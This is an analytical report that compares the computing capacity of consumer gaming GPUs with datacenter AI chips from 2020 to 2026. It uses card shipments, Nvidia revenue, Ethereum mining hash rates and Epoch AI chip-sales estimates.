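Quarterly revenue also helps to choose between the two disputed figures for desktop card shipments in the first quarter of 2022, since JPR's data imply either 10.2 or 13.5 million. Nvidia's gaming revenue rose by 6% to $3.6 billion in the three months to April 2022, so card shipments were probably not well below the 2021 average of 12.3 million a quarter. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2022) shows that gaming revenue then fell by 44% in the next quarter. JPR's shipments also fell, by about 23%, if the first-quarter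 figure was 13.5 million, but rose slightly if it was 10.2 million. The higher figure, and with it the published 37.9 million for the year, is more likely to be right.

Unsold stock distorts revenue as well as JPR's figures. Nvidia attributed part of the 2022 fall in revenue to distributors selling off old cards before ordering more.

### The end of the gaming line in 2026

This check became much weaker in May 2026, when Nvidia (2026) stopped reporting gaming revenue separately. Nvidia now has two divisions, Data Center and Edge Computing. The second covers PCs and game consoles along with workstations, cars, robots and equipment for mobile networks. Our World in Data's *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment* (2026) had to combine four of the former segments to continue the older series.

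PC gaming was probably still the largest part of Nvidia's new Edge Computing division, which had quarterly revenue of $6.4 billion. That was 10% more than in the previous quarter, so the same businesses had brought in about $5.8 billion then, and Nvidia had reported $3.7 billion of that as gaming. Some of the gaming revenue came from consoles, but PC Gamer's *Another quarter, another quarterly update from Nvidia that doesn't mention gaming* was almost certainly wrong to guess that GPUs for PC gamers made up "just a small part" of the division's revenue.

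Gaming's share of Nvidia's Edge Computing revenue has been changing too quickly to estimate current gaming sales with any confidence. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives Edge Computing revenue of $8.2 billion for the quarter to October 2026, up 42% in a year, so the division's businesses earned about $5.8 billion in the same quarter of 2025. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion* gives gaming revenue for that 2025 quarter, which was 74% of the total. Gaming's share fell to 64% in the following quarter.

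Applying those two shares to the $8.2 billion gives gaming revenue of $5.2 to 6.1 billion for the latest quarter. But JPR's desktop card shipments were 7% lower than a year earlier, and if gaming revenue fell by the same percentage, it was only about $4.0 billion. Higher prices and growth in workstations could each explain part of the difference. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's latest financial report removes Gaming as a segment* points out that the new format hides whether supply problems have reduced gaming revenue. The format also hides the number of GPUs sold, since the highest of these revenue estimates would imply 50% more units than the lowest at the same price.

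### The cards that mined Ethereum

Ethereum mining offers the only direct measurement of gaming GPUs at work. Until September 2022, the network paid people whose computers won a guessing contest. Each guess, called a hash, was the result of a calculation on a new input, and the first computer to get a result below a target won. The network adjusted the difficulty, meaning the average number of hashes needed to win, to keep the time between wins roughly constant. Anyone could calculate the miners' total speed, in hashes per second, by dividing the difficulty by the average time between wins.

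At the peak in May 2022, a win took about 15 quadrillion hashes and came every 13.5 seconds or so:

15 quadrillion ÷ 13.5 = 1.1 quadrillion hashes a second.

Ethereum's mining algorithm read 64 blocks of 128 bytes, or 8,192 bytes, for each hash, and GPUs could do the arithmetic faster than they could fetch the data. A card's maximum number of hashes per second was therefore its memory bandwidth in bytes per second divided by 8,192, though miners often gained a little by running the memory above its official speed.

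| Card | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Million hashes a second | Cards needed for the peak, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RX 580 | 256 | 31 | 35 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 448 | 55 | 20 |
| RTX 3080 | 760 | 93 | 12 |
| RTX 3090 | 936 | 114 | 10 |

Even if every miner had used RTX 3090s, reaching the peak hash rate would have taken almost 10 million cards. Some miners used specialised machines instead of GPUs. If those machines supplied a third of the hashes, the minimum would fall to about 6 million GPUs. A more realistic guess is that they supplied a fifth and that the average GPU computed 50 million hashes a second, which gives 18 million GPUs.

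The true number could be higher, because Nvidia slowed mining on many of its cards to leave more for gamers. By early 2022, nearly all the RTX 30 desktop cards it shipped had this limit, although miners found ways around much of it.

Studies of Ethereum's electricity use offer a partial check. Kyle McDonald's *Ethereum Emissions* (2021) estimated power use from the hash rate and the efficiency of mining hardware. The Crypto Carbon Ratings Institute put consumption just before mining ended at about 23 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 2.6 gigawatts. At 150 to 200 watts per card, including its share of the computer's power use, that would supply 13 to 17 million cards. The agreement supports the speed and power assumed for each card, but it doesn't confirm the hash rate, because such studies start from it too.

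The estimated 18 million mining GPUs are only 6% of the shipment-based estimate of 315 million GPUs in use at the end of 2022, so mining can't show whether the installed base was 200 or 300 million. Much lower totals are less plausible, because almost a third of all cards would have been mining if only 60 million had been in use, as the forum estimate assumed. The hash rate can't be used to estimate FLOP/s, because it measures memory bandwidth.

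### Miners' purchases and what became of the cards

JPR estimated that miners bought about 700,000 high-end and midrange cards in the first quarter of 2021, for around $500 million. That is 6% of the 11.8 million desktop cards shipped. News reports put the miners' share at 25%, which would be about 3 million cards if it applied to all shipments. Both figures can be right only if the 25% refers to a smaller group, such as the more expensive gaming cards.

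During that quarter, Ethereum's hash rate rose from about 300 trillion to 470 trillion hashes a second. That increase is equivalent to about 3 million RTX 3060 Ti cards, four times JPR's estimate. The estimate could still be right, because the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, was rising quickly and many people started mining with cards they already owned. Specialised machines also supplied some of the increase. The hash rate reflects all the cards that were mining, regardless of who bought them or when.

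After Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, GPU owners could mine other cryptocurrencies, but these were far too small to keep all the cards profitable. Many miners sold their cards secondhand, often to gamers. Others kept them for games, rented them out for rendering or AI, or left them in storage, and no one counted how many cards ended up in each group.

The shipment-based estimate already counts mining cards that were resold to gamers, but it also counts those that never reached gamers. Suppose miners bought 10 million of the cards shipped from 2020 to 2022, and half of those never reached gamers. With a five-year mean lifetime, the estimate would count fewer than half of those 5 million as still in use at the end of 2026. It would therefore be about 2 million GPUs too high, which is less than 1% of its total.

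## The consumer share of world computing capacity since 2020

Gaming GPUs supplied about 96% of the combined tensor throughput of gaming GPUs and datacenter AI chips at the end of 2020, and will supply about 15% at the end of 2026. Their share of FP32 capacity will have fallen much less, from 99% to about 76%. Gaming capacity will have more than doubled in both measures over those six years, but datacenter tensor throughput will have grown several hundredfold.

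These are shares of two groups of chips, not of all the world's computing. Neither group includes phones, ordinary processors, integrated GPUs or consoles, and adding them would lower the gaming share in every year.

### How Epoch AI counts datacenter chips

Epoch AI's tally covers the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the smaller Chinese designer Cambricon. Few of these companies publish unit sales, so the method varies with what each one discloses.

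Epoch AI estimates the number of chips Nvidia sold by dividing revenue by price. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the price of the main model, the B200, at $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000 each, that revenue corresponds to about 300,000 chips. Two of the quarter's three months fell in 2024, so about 200,000 of the chips belong to that year. Epoch AI lists 201,198 B200s for the last quarter of 2024 and counts each as about 2.5 H100s.

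Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given sales totals that can be used to check Epoch AI's model. By his figures, the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Correcting both estimates to match Huang's would add about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 5% of the world total at the time. Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwells, twice the number of chips, because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

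Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom's AI chip revenue in fiscal 2024 was $12.2 billion, and custom processors made up 65 to 70% of that. Subtracting about $1 billion for Meta, the other large customer, leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for TPUs. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU model from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's profit margin. A TPU v6e costs about $1,600 to $1,900 to make, and Google pays around $4,100 for it.

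An older estimate gives some support to the TPU numbers. Epoch AI used a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis on the electricity supply of Google's datacenters to estimate that Google's TPUs were equivalent to about 650,000 H100s in September 2024. The newer sales estimates add up to 652,000 by that date. The match is partly luck, since the sales data leave out TPUs from before late 2022.

Epoch AI uses other evidence for the smaller suppliers. For AMD, it uses a revenue model like the one for Nvidia, anchored on AMD's statement that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis), and uses a figure close to the higher one. For Cambricon, it works from the number of units in the company's annual report.

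Estimates of Amazon's chips show how large an error can be when a company discloses nothing. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. Amazon then said it had 1.4 million. The correction removes about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, which is more than a third of the capacity of Amazon's chips but only about 4% of the world total.

The last step converts every chip to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's older estimates compared 16-bit speeds, but it now compares dense 8-bit speeds because AI companies widely use 8-bit numbers. The choice rarely matters, because most chips, including the H100, run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Google's old TPU v4 is an exception. It runs no faster with 8-bit numbers, so it counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. For the other chips, multiplying the number of H100-equivalents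 by 989 TFLOPS gives a 16-bit total that can be compared with the one for gaming GPUs.

### The total and how fast it grows

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 total about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a total of more than 15 million in January 2026, when the data for the last quarter of 2025 were incomplete. The rows of the January data add up to 18 million, but they leave out most of that quarter's Nvidia and Google chips and include too many of Amazon's.

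Epoch AI gives ranges for most individual chips but not for the total. Its 90% range for Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025 is 1.16 to 1.61 million H100-equivalents, or about 15% below to 18% above the median. The ranges for TPUs are wider. Errors in the estimates for different chips partly cancel, but a wrong price for one chip affects the estimates for every quarter in which it sold. A margin of 20% either way seems reasonable for the total, which gives 16 to 24 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

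Epoch AI has published several growth rates, and they measure different things.

| Growth per year | Period | What grew |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times (2.2–2.5) | 2019 to 2024 | Stock of Nvidia datacenter chips, after retirements |
| 3.3 times (2.7–4.1) | 2022 to 2025 | Capacity of all tracked chips sold each quarter |
| About 6 times | 2023 | Capacity sold each quarter |
| About 2.5 times | Since 2024 | Capacity sold each quarter |
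| 2.6 times | Latest year, published in November 2026 | Total capacity |

The rate of 3.3 is higher than the more recent 2.5 mainly because it covers the 2023 surge, when Nvidia's H100 went into mass production after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded sales of its next chip, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

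No published total covers the end of 2026, but two of these rates give nearly the same projection. If the stock grows by a factor of 2.6, as Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports for the latest year, it will rise from 20 million to 52 million H100-equivalents. Alternatively, if sales in 2026 are 2.5 times the roughly 13 million sold in 2025, they will add 33 million, for a total of 53 million. Google's chips fit this second rate, as Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, 2.5 times as many as a year earlier. The table below uses 52 million, with a range of about 40 to 65 million.

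### The share year by year

The gaming figures in the table come from applying the shipment method to the end of each year, with a five-year mean lifetime and a separate speed for each cohort. This gives a higher total for 2026 than the central estimate of 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, so every year's result is multiplied by 0.79 to make the 2026 total match that estimate.

Tensor throughput needs one more assumption, because fewer cards had tensor cores in 2020. The RTX cards that fewer than 15% of Nvidia's gaming customers had in early 2021 were faster than average, so suppose that they supplied a fifth of FP32 capacity and that their tensor speed was 3.5 times their FP32 speed. For all gaming GPUs, the ratio of tensor to FP32 speed was then

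0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 1.5.

The table raises this ratio by 0.1 a year until it reaches 2.0 in 2025, the same as in the estimate for late 2026.

The datacenter figures for 2020 to 2022 come from Epoch AI's older series, which covers only Nvidia. Figures for later years use the newer sales data for all designers, corrected for Amazon's disclosure, plus about 0.3 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia chips sold before 2022.

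| End of year | Gaming, million H100-equivalents | Datacenter, million H100-equivalents | Gaming share of tensor throughput | Gaming FP32, 10²¹ FLOP/s | Datacenter FP32, 10²¹ FLOP/s | Gaming share of FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.1 | 0.14 | 96% | 2.1 | 0.02 | 99% |
| 2021 | 3.9 | 0.34 | 92% | 2.4 | 0.03 | 99% |
| 2022 | 4.8 | 0.86 | 85% | 2.8 | 0.06 | 98% |
| 2023 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 74% | 3.0 | 0.12 | 96% |
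| 2024 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 48% | 3.4 | 0.4 | 89% |
| 2025 | 8.0 | 20 | 29% | 3.9 | 0.8 | 83% |
| 2026, projected | 9.5 | 52 | 15% | 4.7 | 1.5 | 76% |

Datacenter chips probably overtook gaming GPUs in total tensor throughput around the end of 2024. The exact quarter is uncertain because the ranges for that date overlap, at 4.2 to 8.9 million H100-equivalents for gaming and 5.6 to 8.4 million for datacenters. In mid-2024 the datacenter total was only about 3.9 million, the bottom of the gaming range at that time. By mid-2025 it had reached about 12.5 million, and even a total 20% lower would have matched the top of the gaming range. Datacenter chips therefore almost certainly overtook gaming GPUs between those two dates.

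The figures for the early years are rougher. Epoch AI warned that Google's TPUs, which the Nvidia series leaves out, might provide as much computing power as Nvidia's chips. Doubling the datacenter total to allow for that would lower the gaming share to 92% in 2020 and 74% in 2022.

Epoch AI's two series also differ for 2022. Using the newer sales data for that year would lower the datacenter total from 0.86 million H100-equivalents to about 0.6 million and raise the gaming share from 85% to 89%. The older figure is higher because that series assumes a chip's price falls by 30% a year, so the same revenue buys more of Nvidia's A100s, the main chip at the time.

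The gaming figures for 2020 may be too high, because Nvidia's sales growth suggests that fewer gaming laptops shipped before the pandemic than the method assumes. Removing 11 million laptop GPUs a year up to 2019 from the estimate would reduce gaming capacity in 2020 by about 9%, but would lower its share of world capacity by less than one percentage point.

### Why FP32 gives a different answer

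The two shares differ so much because designers of datacenter chips have put most of their effort into matrix multiplication. The tensor speed in the next table is for dense 16-bit arithmetic with a 32-bit running total.

| Chip | FP32, TFLOPS | Tensor, TFLOPS | Tensor ÷ FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 15.7 | 125 | 8 |
| A100 (2020) | 19.5 | 312 | 16 |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| B200 (2024) | about 78 | about 2,500 | 32 |
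| RTX 5070 (2025) | 30.9 | 61.7 | 2 |

A B200 has 2.5 times the tensor throughput of an H100 but only about 16% more FP32 throughput. Replacing H100s with B200s therefore lowers gaming GPUs' share of tensor throughput much faster than their share of FP32 throughput. A B200 equals two or three midrange gaming cards in FP32 throughput and about 40 in tensor throughput.

The datacenter FP32 column covers only Nvidia's and AMD's chips, because Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips do most of their arithmetic in matrix units, and their ordinary FP32 speeds are either low or hard to compare. The 2026 figure depends on the assumption that Nvidia still supplies about 60% of new datacenter capacity. Counting every H100-equivalent at the full 67 TFLOPS of an H100 would raise the 2026 datacenter total to 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and lower the gaming share to 57%. Gaming GPUs would still be ahead on the central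 estimate, but the low end of their range, 3.0 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, would be below the datacenter total.

Tensor throughput is the right measure of how much of the world's AI capacity is in people's homes, and FP32 is the right measure for questions about graphics, physical simulation and volunteer science projects. Quoting the FP32 share in an argument about AI would overstate the importance of gaming GPUs about fivefold. A worse mistake is to compare gaming FP32 capacity with datacenter tensor throughput. For 2026, these are 4.7 × 10²¹ and 51 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would give a gaming share of 8%, about half the true tensor share.

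If Nvidia didn't limit the speed of gaming cards' tensor cores, their tensor throughput would be almost twice as high, and their share in 2026 would be about a quarter instead of 15%.

Peak speed may also understate how quickly datacenters have pulled ahead. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. Gaming cards have also become better at running models, but no similar index exists for them.

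### More chips, faster chips and flat card shipments

Nvidia's sales data make it possible to separate growth in the number of datacenter chips from growth in their speed.

| | Third quarter of 2022 | Third quarter of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacenter chips sold | 221,000 | 1,032,000 | 4.7 times |
| Average speed, H100-equivalents | 0.33 | 2.3 | 6.9 times |
| Capacity sold, H100-equivalents | 74,000 | 2,373,000 | 32 times |

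Faster chips contributed more than extra units. If the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 had only matched the average speed of those sold in 2022, they would have added only about 345,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gain in speed comes from larger and more expensive chips rather than better technology, since a B200 costs about three times as much as an A100 did.

Buyers wanted more chips and faster ones because AI models need so much computation. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the computation used to train notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010.

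Over the same three years, yearly shipments of consumer GPUs rose 10%, from about 58 million to 64 million. If their average speed grew by 15% a year, the computing capacity shipped per year grew by a factor of about 1.7, compared with 32 for Nvidia's datacenter chips.

Flat shipments of graphics cards explain little of the fall in the consumer share. If twice as many gaming GPUs were in use at the end of 2026, they would supply 27% of tensor throughput instead of 15%. To keep the 96% share they had in 2020, gamers would need about 130 times as many GPUs as they have, or more than 30 billion.

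### Nvidia's revenue as a second view

Nvidia sells most of the chips in both groups, so its revenue shows the same shift without requiring assumptions about lifetimes or speeds. Fiscal 2020 roughly matches calendar 2019. The datacenter figures for fiscal 2023 to 2026 come from Epoch AI, and the rest come from Nvidia's own results.

| Fiscal period | Datacenter revenue, $ billion | Gaming revenue, $ billion | Datacenter ÷ gaming |
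|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 2021 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 0.9 |
| 2022 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 15.0 | 9.1 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 47.5 | 10.4 | 4.6 |
| 2025 | 115.3 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| 2026, first three quarters | 131.4 | 12.3 | 10.7 |
| Quarter to April 2026 | 75.2 | less than 6.4 | more than 11.8 |
| Quarter to October 2026 | 107.6 | less than 8.2 | more than 13.1 |

The last two rows give only minimum ratios, because they use revenue for the whole Edge Computing division. If gaming made up 64% of that division's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, as it had in the previous quarter, the ratio was about 18.

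Datacenter revenue overtook gaming revenue in fiscal 2023, about two years before datacenter chips overtook gaming GPUs in total tensor throughput. Part of the reason is that gamers get more peak speed for their money. In 2025 Nvidia earned about $254 per gaming GPU, or roughly $5 for each TFLOPS of tensor speed. A B200 at $37,000 works out at about $15 per TFLOPS, and an H100 at $25,000 at about $25. A dollar of gaming revenue therefore stood for three to five times as much tensor throughput as a dollar of datacenter revenue. (Datacenter revenue also includes cables, switches and other networking equipment, which add no FLOP/s.)

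The rest of the delay arose because the stock of gaming GPUs had built up over many years. Datacenter chips sold in 2023 had the computing capacity of about 1.3 million H100s, compared with 1.5 to 1.9 million for new gaming GPUs. In 2024 the figures were 5.3 million and 1.9 to 2.4 million. Datacenter chips therefore began adding more capacity than gaming GPUs around the start of 2024, and it took about another year of sales for their total capacity to exceed that of all the gaming GPUs already in use.

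The ratio of datacenter to gaming revenue hardly rose between fiscal 2025 and 2026 because gaming had an unusually good year. The gaming share of total tensor throughput still fell from 48% to 29% during 2025. This share keeps falling as long as datacenter sales stay far above gaming sales, even if the ratio between them stops rising.

### Chips that are missing, idle or retired

Epoch AI counts chips when suppliers deliver them, but a datacenter may need months to install them. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and had cut this to weeks by the end of that year. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter and 12 million if it was two quarters.

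*Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis, puts global capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. Suppliers had sold almost exactly that much by the end of December 2025, which fits the shorter delay.

This objection is the strongest, because the gaming estimate already allows one quarter for a card to reach its user. If datacenter chips are given the same delay, they overtook gaming GPUs in early 2025, and the gaming share at the end of 2026 is 19%. A delay of two quarters would raise the share to 23%.

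Another mismatch is that the gaming estimate removes old cards, but the newer datacenter tally doesn't remove old chips. Applying the same five-year survival curve to datacenter chips would remove less than 5% of their capacity at the end of 2026, since more than 60% of it will have been sold that year. A three-year mean lifetime would remove only about 10%. Lifetime also had a limited effect in Epoch AI's older Nvidia series, where reducing the mean from nine years to three lowered the 2024 total from about 4 × 10²¹ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

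The tally also leaves out some accelerators. Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of chips that it designed itself, though most are probably older models much slower than an H100. Microsoft, Intel and startups such as Cerebras and Groq also make AI chips. Epoch AI thinks these chips together supply less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

Gaming cards in company servers count as datacenter capacity, and the gaming estimate already excludes them. If they are 3% of desktop cards but four times as fast as the rest, they have the tensor throughput of about 0.9 million H100s today, too little to change the gaming share. They might have mattered more in 2020, when the same assumptions give about 0.3 million H100-equivalents, twice the total for Nvidia's datacenter chips. Adding them to the datacenter total would lower that year's gaming share from 96% to about 88%.

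| Treatment of datacenter chips | Gaming share of tensor throughput, end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| All chips sold | 15% |
| One-quarter delay before use | 19% |
| Two-quarter delay before use | 23% |
| Five-year mean lifetime | 16% |
| Untracked chips are 10% of the total | 14% |
| Gaming cards in servers added | 15% |

The gaming share at the end of 2026 is probably between 10 and 25%, allowing for these corrections and the uncertainty in both totals. None of the corrections would raise it back to half.

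### A smaller share of a larger total

The capacity of gaming GPUs rose in every year of the table. Between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026, their FP32 throughput grew about 2.3 times and their tensor throughput about 3 times. Today's gaming GPUs have more rated tensor throughput than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2024.

The world's gaming GPUs also have more computing capacity than any single AI developer had a year ago. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when the world's gaming GPUs were equivalent to about 8 million H100s. But OpenAI's chips are in datacenters with fast connections and run for most of the day. If gamers use their cards for two hours a day, the GPUs running at an average moment in late 2026 have the throughput of about 0.8 million H100s, or 1.5% of the datacenter total.

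The gaming share will probably keep falling even if gaming capacity keeps growing. At the latest growth rates, datacenter capacity would reach about 135 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 and gaming capacity about 11 million, cutting the gaming share to 8%. A decline in card shipments would make only a small difference. If shipments fell by 9.1% a year, as Peddie forecast in November 2026, and new cards were 15% faster each year, the capacity shipped each year would still grow by about 5% a year.

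Gaming capacity would shrink only if the cards leaving use had more total FLOP/s than the new cards entering use. Cards shipped in 2020 average about 12 TFLOPS in FP32 and new ones about 28, so about 43 new cards can replace the capacity of 100 retired cards from 2020.
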